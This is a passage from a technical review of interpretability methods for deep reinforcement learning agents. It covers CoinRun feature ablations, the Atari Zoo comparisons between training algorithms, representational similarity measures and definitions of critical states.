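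Both groups studied Atari, so the games' visual simplicity cannot explain the disagreement. It might explain why game agents in general are harder to visualize than photograph classifiers, though the best evidence on that comes from a different game.

### CoinRun and the return to real examples

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL vision*, Hilton, Cammarata, Olah and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the game for about two billion steps. The agent received one 64-by-64-pixel color image at a time, with its speed shown in a corner as two shaded squares.

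Activation maximization gave reasonable images for the network's first layer. Beyond that, it produced only "featureless clouds of color". The group tried to fix this in many ways:

- They used more jitter, and less.
- They penalized the extreme colors that kept appearing in the images.
- They maximized combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and tried to exaggerate the network's response to a reference image.
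- They retrained the agent on randomly generated artwork and on noisy images.
- They briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

None of this noticeably improved the pictures. They were synthesized for hidden neurons, so the choice between hidden neurons and outputs cannot fully explain the quality of the pictures for game agents.

Hilton and colleagues believe the reason is that CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. The network can identify an object from a small arrangement of pixels, a shortcut that works on the game's own images. Activation maximization searches among all possible images, where the same shortcut gives unpredictable results. Rupprecht and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The random artwork was a partial test of this idea. If the narrow range of images were the whole problem, more varied artwork should have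 helped, but it didn't. Hilton and colleagues reply that even the modified game may be solvable with shortcuts, so the test doesn't settle whether their explanation is right.

They therefore went back to real examples. They ran a few thousand frames through the network and used non-negative matrix factorization, which describes the activity of many channels as a sum of a few recurring patterns. For each pattern, they displayed the image patches that activated it most. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, many of these patterns matched things in the game, such as coins, buzzsaws and the ends of platforms. Others were mixed, such as one the group labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The group found the patterns much harder to interpret in agents trained on only 100 levels, and suspects that interpretable features depend on varied training levels.

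A clear label could still be incomplete. The coin pattern also responded to the left speed square when it was white, which meant the agent was running right at full speed. The group found this by searching for the best example at each screen position separately, and a list of the strongest patches from the whole screen could have missed it.

Hilton and colleagues then tested two of their labels by editing the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received a chosen pattern. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

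| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw pattern | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy pattern | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw pattern made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common and left other failures nearly unchanged. This shows that the agent uses the pattern, so it is much stronger evidence than a picture that resembles a buzzsaw. In the last row, an agent that cannot see buzzsaws at all hits them far more often than the edited agent does, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

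### Agents with memory

Synthesized inputs are harder to use with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. A single image can't show what a neuron in such a network responds to if the response depends on earlier events. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, point out that an agent can also store information in its surroundings, for instance by going to a place and later acting on where it is. Unrealistic images would destroy that information. They trained a generator to produce whole sequences of play and searched for sequences that raise or lower the activity of one hidden neuron. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* had used a generator in much the same way for single photographs.

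*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes a similar generator and checks its interpretations by altering the agent's internal activity and predicting how the agent's behavior would change.

### Studying neurons without synthesized images

More recent studies of game agents often don't use synthesized images. They count neurons, switch them off, or compare their activity with a list of known game events.

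Norton studied agents for four Atari games with 64 neurons in each of two fully connected layers. Norton counts a neuron as active if its average response is above 0.01. In normally trained agents, between 49 and 64 neurons in the first of these layers were active, so the image for one neuron covers only a small part of what the layer does. Norton also trained agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, and these agents used far fewer neurons. One learned to win at Pong by as many as 19 points out of a possible 21 with three active neurons in that layer.

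Because there were only three neurons, Norton could examine each one. The activity of two of them depended strongly on whether the agent was moving up, moving down or staying still. The third neuron's activity hardly differed between these actions, but switching it off cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton concludes that it mainly encodes the value of the state, because its activity rises and falls with the network's value estimate. The evidence for this is mixed. One of the other two neurons correlates with the value almost equally well (0.513 against 0.516). The agent was trained with PPO, which, like A2C, produces a policy and a separate value estimate. Only the policy chooses actions during play, so removing a neuron that affected only the value estimate would not change the score. The drop in score therefore shows that the third neuron also influences the policy.

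A single neuron may be the wrong thing to study. In Norton's normally trained Breakout agents, about 51 neurons were active in the first fully connected layer, but activity in the next layer varied mostly along about four independent directions, with many neurons rising and falling together. An image for one of these directions might be more informative than an image for any one neuron, although Hilton and colleagues tried maximizing directions in CoinRun and it did not help.

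One way to look for these directions is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) applied the technique to an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In that agent's network, every interpretable feature the autoencoder found was already present in a single channel. The channels also matched the agent's actions better than the autoencoder's features did, by an average of 5.9 percent on a score that combines false alarms and misses. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later described how a Sokoban agent plans, using channels that represent the movements of boxes.

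Comparing activity with known events can also mislead. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a maze agent's layers whether there was cheese at a particular position. The probes scored about 99 percent on most convolutional layers, but the probe on the first one already scored 99.88 percent, so most of this information was easy to read almost directly from the pixels. A high score shows that the information is available in a layer, but the agent may not use it.

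## Comparing training algorithms with a public collection of agents

A synthesized image of one neuron describes only one network, so it can't show whether the training algorithm tends to produce neurons like that one, or whether a second run would have learned something else. Answering these questions requires several agents from each algorithm, with similar networks and the same kind of input. Such and colleagues built the Atari Zoo to provide them, and made a first set of comparisons of the agents' weights, how well the agents coped with noise, and how they played.

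Few researchers could compare training algorithms this way before. According to Uber, research groups nearly always trained their own agents at great expense and then threw them away. Different software packages stored networks differently, and scores were the only results everyone published.

### What the zoo contains

Such and colleagues trained agents on 55 games with A2C, Ape-X, IMPALA, evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm. They ran each algorithm at least three times per game from different random starting weights, for a total of at least 825 runs. They took the DQN and Rainbow agents from *Dopamine*, the Google software that Castro and Bellemare (2018) had announced a few months earlier in *Introducing a New Framework for Flexible and Reproducible Reinforcement Learning Research*.

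All the agents have the same three convolutional layers, but the later layers differ between algorithms, so comparing weights directly is fair only in the convolutional layers.

The agents also differ in how long they trained and how well they play, so the zoo includes several snapshots of each run. These were taken before training; after one, two, four, six and ten hours; after 400 million and one billion frames; at a human-level score, if the run reached one; and at the end of training. Researchers can therefore compare two algorithms after equal time, after equal experience or at equal skill.

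For DQN and Rainbow, two of the seven algorithms, the collection includes only final agents, with no earlier snapshots for comparing them at equal skill. Such and colleagues point out that researchers can't control for performance with final agents alone, which matters because Rainbow usually outscores DQN.

The researchers let every saved agent play for 2,500 steps and stored the frames, the observations, the console's memory and the activity of the hidden layers. Others can analyze these records without running the game. The software also downloads agents, makes videos of their activity and passes the agents to Lucid, the library that produced the synthesized images.

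The first version of the paper, for a 2018 workshop, covered six algorithms. Such and colleagues added IMPALA before publishing the final version in 2019 in the proceedings of IJCAI, an AI conference. The project's GitHub page, Uber's *Atari Zoo*, still lists only four algorithms that the group trained itself, one fewer than the paper. Most comparisons below use 13 of the 55 games, a subset taken from earlier research.

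### Structure in the first-layer filters

Such and colleagues often found edge-detector-like structure in some first-layer filters of agents trained by gradient descent (A2C, Ape-X, Rainbow and DQN). The filters from evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm looked less regular.

Such and colleagues found that the evolved filters looked less regular even in games where the evolved agents scored about as well as the others. Low scores alone therefore don't seem to explain the difference, although filters also look random in games that a gradient-trained agent fails to learn. The team judged regularity by eye and did not measure it.

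The training methods may explain this. Neighboring pixels in a game frame are usually similar, so gradient descent tends to change neighboring weights in similar ways. The genetic algorithm changes each weight independently, so it favors smooth filters only if smoothness improves the score. Evolution strategies estimate a direction of improvement for 1.7 million weights from only 5,000 random changes, which leaves a lot of noise in each weight.

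An agent may not need regular filters. Norton trained agents that played Pong well even though their convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. Evolved agents might also leave their first layer close to random and rely mostly on later layers. The zoo includes the untrained networks, so researchers could check how far the evolved filters moved from their starting point.

### Weight on past and present frames

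Such and colleagues checked whether agents rely more on the newest of the four frames by averaging the absolute first-layer weights for each frame and dividing each average by the newest frame's. They did this for three runs of each algorithm in a sample of games, and for random filters.

In agents trained by gradient descent, the weights for older frames were smaller. Such and colleagues suggest that this is because the current frame has more influence on the gradient of the reward. Evolved agents did not show this pattern, even when trained with evolution strategies that also penalized large weights, so a penalty that shrinks less useful weights does not seem to explain the pattern on its own.

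Small weights on old frames don't prove that an agent ignores them. To detect movement, a filter only has to compare two frames, and a modest weight on the older one may be enough. Such and colleagues therefore checked their measure against one based on behavior. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, had estimated how much past frames help to predict an agent's next action:

$$M_i = I(A_t;\, Z_{t-i} \mid X_t,\, Z_{t-i+1:t-1})$$

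Here $A_t$ is the action, $X_t$ is the newest frame, and $Z_{t-i}$ is the frame, action and reward from $i$ steps earlier. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, $M_2$ measures how much the events of two steps ago improve a prediction of the action for someone who already knows everything more recent.

Dann and colleagues trained DQN agents on 49 games and recorded 10,000 games played by each agent. To exclude chance results, they repeated the calculation 100 times with randomly drawn actions and kept a result only if it reached the 95th percentile of the random results. Memory use differed sharply between games.

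Such and colleagues ranked the games by how large DQN's weights on the past three frames were relative to those on the newest frame. Dann and colleagues had identified eight games in which the agent uses memory, and three of these ranked in the top four. Six ranked in the top twelve, counting only games that both groups had studied. Twelve games picked at random from 49 would include about two of the eight, so the match is well above chance. But it is partial, since half of the top twelve were not among the eight.

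The two groups used different DQN agents, so the overlap probably reflects the games more than any individual network. A newer paper, *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, tests the need for memory by changing the game. It introduces pairs of Atari-like games in which one version shows the full state and the other hides part of it, with the rest of the interface unchanged.

### Noise in the observations

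Good agents should cope with small changes in their input. Such and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to the observations and measured how much the scores fell. Agents trained with algorithms that adjust the policy directly, such as A2C and evolution strategies, lost a smaller fraction of their noise-free scores than agents trained with value-based algorithms.

This may only mean that their scores were lower to begin with. Suppose one agent drops from 1,000 points to 800 and another from 10,000 to 5,000. The first keeps 80 percent of its score and the second only half, but the second still scores far higher. Such and colleagues therefore also divided every score by the best score of any algorithm in that game. On this scale, the value-based agents did better overall. An agent with a simple strategy, such as staying in one place and shooting, may also need less detail from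 the screen.

One remedy is to compare agents of equal skill. Such and colleagues planned to repeat the test with the zoo's human-level snapshots, but these don't exist for DQN or Rainbow.

A later experiment avoids part of the problem. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained agents with A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN on four games. QR-DQN is a value-based method that, like Rainbow, predicts a distribution of returns. When they changed the color of the bricks in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. QR-DQN had previously scored about 400 points, similar to A2C and PPO, so a difference in skill can't explain its failure.

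Recolored bricks are a specific change, though, and other changes may favor value-based agents. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained agents on rotated game screens and found that the rotation affected DQN's scores less than PPO's.

### Noise in the weights

Such and colleagues also added noise to the agents' weights. They expected the evolved agents to withstand it best, because both evolutionary algorithms randomly change weights during training. Instead, they found no clear trend overall, though A2C and IMPALA, neither of which is evolutionary, were more robust than the others.

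The prediction had good grounds in the case of evolution strategies, because the algorithm maximizes the average score of a network's randomly altered copies:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(\theta + \epsilon)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $f$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the size of the random changes. A network that scores well only with very precise weights has a low $J$, because most of its altered copies play badly. The algorithm should therefore tend to find networks that still play well when their weights are changed.

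Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) had confirmed this in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, using a simulated humanoid robot that learns to walk. They compared evolution strategies with a genetic algorithm and with TRPO, which, like A2C, adjusts the policy by gradient descent. They took ten networks from each method, all with about the same score, made 1,000 altered copies of each, and divided the median copy's score by the original's. Networks from evolution strategies kept significantly more of their score than those from TRPO. The genetic algorithm's networks were the least robust, even when the changes were as small as the mutations used to train them.

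The genetic algorithm's weak result in the zoo was not very surprising, because the algorithm never averages over altered copies of a network and so does not directly select for tolerant ones. The result for evolution strategies does need explaining, and the two experiments differ in several ways that could account for it.

Such and colleagues changed only the convolutional weights of the zoo's agents, because the later layers differ between algorithms. The convolutional layers hold about 78,000 of the network's 1.7 million weights, whereas evolution strategies change all the weights during training. Weight size may also matter, because noise of a given strength disturbs a small weight more than a large one, and evolution strategies keep weights small by penalizing large ones. The zoo's agents also had unequal scores, while Lehman and colleagues used agents with matched scores.

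There is also a theoretical objection. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that, as the number of weights grows, evolution strategies become equivalent to finite differences, a standard way to estimate a gradient by measuring the effect of tiny changes. If so, the preference for tolerant networks should fade in large networks. The zoo's network has about ten times as many weights as the robot's, so its result fits this argument, but other explanations could also account for it.

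### Recognizing an algorithm by its frames

Such and colleagues also tested whether agents trained with different algorithms play in recognizably different ways. For each game, they trained a small image classifier to identify, from a single grayscale frame, the algorithm whose agent had produced it. They used 2,501 frames from each agent and tested the classifier on 20 percent of them.

The results are F1 scores. For each algorithm, precision $p$ is the share of frames attributed to it that came from it, and recall $r$ is the share of its frames that the classifier attributed to it. The F1 score is $2pr/(p+r)$, which reaches 1 only if precision and recall are both 1. The table shows the average over algorithms.

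| Games | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Amidar, Asterix, Asteroids, Venture, Zaxxon | 0.96 |
| Frostbite | 0.94 |
| Kangaroo | 0.93 |
| Enduro, Gravitar | 0.92 |
| Skiing | 0.90 |
| Seaquest | 0.88 |
| Assault | 0.86 |
| Atlantis | 0.73 |

The classifier identified every algorithm in every game with an F1 of at least 0.5. In Seaquest, it mostly confused A2C, evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm with one another.

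The classifier's high accuracy shows that the agents' frames differ, but style of play is only one possible reason. A better agent gets further, so its frames can show later stages of the game, fewer bricks or a higher score. A classifier that uses the score display could do well without detecting any strategy. In Venture, DQN and A2C often fail to learn, yet the classifier still reached 0.96, so high accuracy doesn't require well-developed strategies.

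Another problem is that successive frames are nearly identical. Such and colleagues describe the test set as a share of the frames, not as separate runs. If frames from one run ended up in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have learned to recognize individual agents instead of algorithms. Testing it only on runs excluded from the training set would rule this out.

Individual agents may well be recognizable. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats every run as a separate style. It uses playstyle distance, which groups similar screens and compares what two agents do in the same group, removing much of the effect of progress. The study covers 20 agents for each of seven games, including Seaquest, with five runs each of DQN, Rainbow and two related algorithms.

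### Seaquest and the shared map of memory

Researchers often summarize an agent's experience with t-SNE, which arranges complex data on a flat map so that similar items lie close together. They usually apply it to the activity of a hidden layer. That doesn't work for comparing agents, because neurons in the same position can learn different roles in each training run, and neuron 12 in one network may have no counterpart in another.

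Such and colleagues instead used the console's 1,024 bits of memory, which have the same meaning for every agent playing the same game. They combined the memory states from all available runs, reduced each to 50 numbers and placed them on one map. In Seaquest, the states reached by A2C and evolution strategies largely overlapped, while those reached by Ape-X occupied separate regions.

The map doesn't show what makes two states similar. The memory also stores the score and other counters, so two states may be far apart on the map because one agent has got further in the game rather than because it steers differently. t-SNE mainly preserves relationships between nearby points, so the distance between separate groups is hard to interpret.

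Such and colleagues got a clearer answer from videos showing three independent runs of each algorithm side by side. In Seaquest, all three runs of A2C, evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm used the same poor strategy of diving to the bottom and shooting until the submarine's oxygen ran out. The DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X agents played in more sophisticated ways. In a map of an Ape-X agent's hidden activity, one group of states corresponded to the agent repeatedly surfacing to refill its oxygen.

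Staying at the bottom is a local optimum, because a small change toward surfacing takes time away from shooting and can lower the score. Such and colleagues suggest that learning the value of each action helps an agent escape this optimum. A value-based agent can learn that a full oxygen tank leads to more reward, then pass this value back to the earlier steps that lead to the surface.

The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Unlike A2C and the evolutionary algorithms, DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X also learn from a large store of past experience, so they could train many times on a rare successful trip to the surface. Results from one game also don't show that direct policy search usually gets stuck.

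### Similar play from different networks

A2C's filters look like those of DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X, but it plays Seaquest like the evolutionary algorithms. This is the zoo's best evidence that the similarity of two agents' filters doesn't determine whether they share a strategy. The classifier, the memory map and the videos are therefore evidence about behavior. The filter comparisons are the zoo's only systematic comparisons of the networks' internals.

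The number of runs limits both kinds of evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites two studies of this problem. Henderson and colleagues (2018) found that the same algorithm could produce learning curves that did not overlap when they changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance events. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that, on an Atari benchmark with very short training, comparing averages of five runs per game suggested a nonexistent improvement more than half the time.

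The zoo has as few as three runs per game. Averaging over many games makes general trends more reliable but doesn't help with claims about a single game. The claim about the Seaquest strategy has more support than most, because all nine runs of the three algorithms ended up with that strategy.

Behavior can shape representation, so unequal skill is a problem for studies of the network too. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO agents had to pass information about three features through a two-dimensional bottleneck, so some features interfered with each other. Agents that at first tended to avoid the better of two options developed more interference between the features tied to that option, and later received less reward from it. Agents with the opposite starting preference developed different interference. The difference disappeared when the bottleneck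 had 64 dimensions.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes from experiments of this kind that the similarity between two runs' representations can depend on the policies they reached. An A2C agent that never surfaces in Seaquest is unlikely to learn to represent what happens at the surface. If its network differs from Ape-X's, the difference may come from the part of the game it experienced, and only indirectly from the algorithm.

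### Measuring whether two networks group states alike

Current methods compare hidden layers without matching individual neurons. They run both agents on the same states and compare which states produce similar activations in each network.

Suppose two neurons in one network respond to three game states with (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two neurons in another respond with (0, 2), (0, 2) and (2, 0). Both networks treat the first two states alike and the third differently, even though their numbers don't match. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, records this pattern in a table of the similarity between every pair of states. Researchers can then compare the tables of two networks, or check which kinds of states each network groups together.

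Centered kernel alignment (CKA) summarizes the comparison in one number. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) uses it to compare other kinds of agents with a DQN and gives the formula

$$\text{CKA}(x,y) = \frac{\lVert y^T x\rVert_F^2}{\lVert x^T x\rVert_F\,\lVert y^T y\rVert_F}$$

Each row of $x$ holds one network's responses to one state, and the same row of $y$ holds the other network's responses to that state. Each column holds one neuron's responses minus their average. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and the two small networks above score exactly 1 because reordering the neurons or doubling all their responses doesn't change CKA.

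The measure can be too sensitive to differences in network design and may underestimate the similarity between layers of different types. This is a reason to apply it first to the convolutional layers that the zoo's agents share, and then to the later layers, which differ.

Halvagal and colleagues used similarity analysis to compare DQN and PPO at equal skill. They trained networks of the same design, apart from the outputs, to find their way through a maze with six two-way choices. They then looked at pairs of states with the same best action, and at pairs in which the states are equivalent because of a symmetry in the maze but may have different best actions. In Pong, for example, a ball approaching the top of the screen and a mirrored ball approaching the bottom have the same value but require opposite moves.

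DQN and PPO both solved the maze, but after training DQN responded similarly to symmetric states, while PPO responded similarly to states with the same best action. Some pairs of states fit both descriptions, but too few to explain the result. About 30 percent of all pairs shared the best action and 2.4 percent were symmetric, and 5 percent of the pairs that shared the best action were also symmetric.

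DQN and PPO also differ in how they collect data. Unlike DQN, PPO has no store of past experience and learns from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm, SARSA, on a smaller version of the maze. SARSA estimates values, as DQN does, but learns from its current policy, as PPO does. It grouped the symmetric states as DQN did, which suggests that the objective is the main cause.

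In this maze, symmetric states also have equal value, so DQN may just be grouping states by expected reward. The effect also appeared in Pong, but it was weaker. Halvagal and colleagues could only approximate that game's full symmetry with mirrored screens, and they note that neurons with small receptive fields may poorly represent a symmetry of the whole screen.

They also tested whether the difference affects later learning by training agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong and then continuing on another of these games. DQN and QR-DQN usually benefited from the earlier game, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. The clear exception was the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the direction of the symmetry changes. With three runs per combination and no experiment that changed the representation itself, the results suggest but don't prove that the symmetry caused the benefit.

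### Comparing what the agents rely on

Beylier and colleagues used saliency maps to measure which objects on the screen matter to an agent, which a similarity score doesn't show. For each of 50 game screens, they calculated how much every pixel contributed to the network's output through the last hidden layer, then added up the contributions for each object, such as the ball or the player's paddle. They call the result an attention profile. Every agent saw the same screens, so differences in progress could not affect the comparison.

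For each game, they trained ten agents with each of their four algorithms, and all 40 agents had the same network architecture. Agents from the same algorithm had much more similar profiles than agents from different ones. On a scale from 0 (no separation between the algorithms) to 1 (complete separation), scores ranged from 0.80 for Pong to 0.93 for Ms. Pacman. The separation was statistically significant in every game, and the main findings held with three other saliency methods.

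In Breakout, all the algorithms first shifted from the bricks and the score display toward the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60 percent for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20 percent for A2C and PPO. The brick-color test checked this finding and, as expected, hurt only the agents that relied heavily on the bricks. Changing the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any algorithm.

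Beylier and colleagues trace part of DQN's reliance on bricks to its store of past experience, but Halvagal and colleagues found that the learning objective mattered more than how an agent collects data. These results are compatible because the first concerns which objects influence the output, and the second concerns which states the network groups together. Still, they mean that calling DQN "value-based" doesn't fully explain why its representation is different.

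### Collections of agents today

None of these newer comparisons relied on the Atari Zoo. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* used agents newly trained with *Dopamine*. Beylier and colleagues trained theirs with the widely used software package Stable-Baselines3, and Halvagal and colleagues also trained their own. Training new agents lets researchers choose the algorithms, number of runs and snapshots they need. The zoo also has no agents trained with PPO, which both comparisons of hidden layers included.

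The age of the zoo's software is another obstacle, since it requires a version of TensorFlow below 2.0. The zoo's networks can still be useful, and the package can export them to ONNX, a format that other software can read.

Other collections serve different purposes. bit-ml offers trained DQN-style agents with code that fits in two files and needs no reinforcement learning framework. DeepMind's *DQN Zoo* is a set of reference programs for training agents on 57 games, not a collection of trained agents. Some researchers also publish the networks from individual studies. For instance, *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes plans to release the study's saved models along with its other data.

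## What makes a state critical, extreme or fragile

An agent passes through thousands of states in a game, and in most of them its next action hardly matters. Researchers need a formula to find the important ones, which they often call critical states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists eight works that summarize agents using critical states and notes that their definitions vary. Rupprecht and colleagues use the term for states in which the agent can get a very high or a very low reward, while others use it for states in which the choice of action matters.

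Four separate properties are involved:

- A state has an extreme value if all of its actions are good or all are bad.
- A state has high stakes if its best action is much better than its worst. From here on, "critical" means high stakes.
- A policy is decided in a state if it puts nearly all its probability on one action or a few.
- A choice is fragile if the top two actions are nearly tied, or if a small change to the observation makes the agent choose differently.

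The table applies several measures to four made-up states with three actions each. The last column is the entropy of the policy, which is taken to be the softmax of the Q-values. The entropy is zero if the agent always picks the same action and 1.58 bits if it picks each of the three with equal probability.

| Q-values | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average | Highest minus second | Entropy (bits) |
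|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 1 | 8 | 5.33 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 9, 9, 1 | 8 | 2.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9, 8.9, 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.58 |
| 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0 | 1.58 |

With (9, 1, 1), the choice matters a lot and the best action is clear, as when a submarine has a shark in front of it and only one way out. With (9, 9, 1), the gap between best and worst is just as large, but the agent can take either of two good actions and only has to avoid the third. With (9, 8.9, 8.8), a tiny error can change the agent's choice, but this lowers the value by at most 0.2. If this agent's states are usually worth about 5, the value is also extreme, because every action is good. With (1, 1, 0.9), every action is bad and the choice hardly matters. For example, the submarine might already be too deep to reach the surface before its oxygen runs out.

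A policy can strongly favor one action even when the stakes are low. If the softmax first divides the Q-values by 0.01, the policy for Q-values of (9, 8.9, 8.8) picks the top action more than 99.99 percent of the time. A DQN is the extreme case because, apart from occasional random moves, it takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

### Where the definitions come from

The gap between best and worst action comes from research on teaching. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent teach a beginner by suggesting actions, but only a limited number of times. To save its suggestions for the moments that mattered, the teacher calculated the importance of each state,

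$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

and gave advice only when the result reached a threshold. In Pac-Man, the importance rose in periodic peaks during a game, since a few moves can lose the game or earn a large reward and most others are trivial.

Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who had applied it to a learner's own Q-values to estimate the learner's confidence. They used the teacher's fully learned Q-values instead, which they considered a better guide to importance. The formula therefore measures different things depending on whose Q-values it uses, and it may reflect a half-trained agent's training more than the game.

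*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used the same formula to summarize an agent for human viewers. The program ran 50 games of Pac-Man, selected five of the most important states and made a 40-step clip around each. Forty people compared clips of agents trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games and chose which agent they wanted to play for them. With the selected clips, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The advantage over random clips was clear for only one of the three pairs of agents, but a second experiment with 48 people found it for all three.

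Amir and Amir point out that their formula has a weakness when there are many actions, because the worst action may be one the agent would never consider. An Atari agent can have 18 actions, and its Q-value for an action it almost never takes is based on little experience.

Another limit is that the algorithm selects states for each agent separately. *I Don't Think So* (2021) argues that this makes the summaries poorly suited to comparing two agents, and instead summarizes the states where the agents disagree.

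Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give two definitions of a critical state. In the first, the entropy of the policy is below a threshold $t$. In the second, the best action beats the average one by more than a threshold:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, and the average is what an agent could expect if it acted at random for one step. A second good action raises this average and so lowers the measure, which drops from 5.33 to 2.67 in the table. However, the measure also depends on the number of bad actions. It is 4 with one action worth 9 and one worth 1, but about 7.6 with one worth 9 and seventeen worth 1, although the agent faces much the same decision.

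The entropy definition doesn't work for a nearly deterministic policy, because every state then counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with soft actor-critic, which rewards random behavior as well as a high return, so the agents learn to act randomly where their choice has little effect. The researchers still found Q-values more reliable in practice, since a policy can learn to raise its entropy in ways that don't affect the outcome. For example, an Atari agent could switch between "up" and "up with fire" when the fire button has no effect.

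### Target functions for a search

Rupprecht and colleagues turned some of these properties into target functions for a search over generated frames. The search minimizes the sum of the target function and a penalty for unusual frames, so the target function negates any quantity to be maximized.

Their main building block is a soft maximum, a weighted average in which higher Q-values get much larger weights:

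$$M_\beta(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

The ordinary maximum depends on only one action at a time, and its gradient jumps when a different action's value becomes the highest. The soft maximum $M_\beta$ changes smoothly, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how closely it follows the true maximum. The soft minimum is $m_\beta(q) = -M_\beta(-q)$.

For Q-values of 1, 2 and 4 and $\beta = 1$, the weights are about 2.72, 7.39 and 54.60. The soft maximum is

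$$\frac{1 \times 2.72 + 2 \times 7.39 + 4 \times 54.60}{64.71} \approx 3.65$$

and the soft minimum is about 1.36. The difference is 2.28, against a true gap of 3. With $\beta = 5$ it is about 2.99. As $\beta$ approaches zero, both quantities approach the plain average of 2.33 and the gap disappears. Multiplying all the Q-values by ten changes the weights as much as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so one setting of $\beta$ may not suit games with very different Q-values.

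At low $\beta$, the soft maximum can also fall when a Q-value rises. If the lowest of the three Q-values rises from 1 to 2, the soft maximum falls from 3.65 to 3.57, because weight shifts from the strong action to the weak one. A search for states in which every action is bad could therefore lower the soft maximum slightly by improving the worst action. A larger $\beta$ makes the effect smaller.

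Some of the signs printed in the 2019 preprint are inconsistent with a search that minimizes. The table compares the printed functions with a set whose signs are consistent.

| Target | What the search should find | Printed function | Function to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action, such as left | A high Q-value for that action | $-q_{left}$ | $-q_{left}$ |
| $T^-$ | Even the best action is bad | $M_\beta(q)$ | $M_\beta(q)$ |
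| $T^+$ | Even the worst action is good | $m_\beta(q)$ | $-m_\beta(q)$ |
| $T^\pm$ | A large gap between best and worst | $M_\beta(q) - m_\beta(q)$ | $m_\beta(q) - M_\beta(q)$ |
| $S^+$ | A high return after a random action | $\sum_i q_i$ | $-\sum_i q_i$ |
| $S^-$ | A low return after a random action | $-\sum_i q_i$ | $\sum_i q_i$ |

The preprint defines $T^+(q)$ as $-T^-(-q)$, which is the soft minimum. Minimizing it would find states whose worst action is as bad as possible, the opposite of what Rupprecht and colleagues describe. Minimizing the printed $T^\pm$ would find states in which the choice of action makes no difference. The published images fit the intended meanings. The $T^+$ image for Pong, for example, shows the agent scoring a point. So the mistake is probably in the formulas, not the experiments.

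Correcting the sign of $T^+$ also requires changing the definition of $T^\pm$. The preprint defines $T^\pm$ as $T^- - T^+$, which becomes the soft maximum plus the soft minimum once $T^+$ is corrected. In the example above, this sum is 5.01, which measures how good the state is overall, not the gap between them. The consistent definition is $T^\pm = -(T^- + T^+)$.

The preprint's methods section also mentions a target $S^\pm$ but gives no formula. Defining it the same way as $T^\pm$ would not produce anything new, because $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the same sum with opposite signs.

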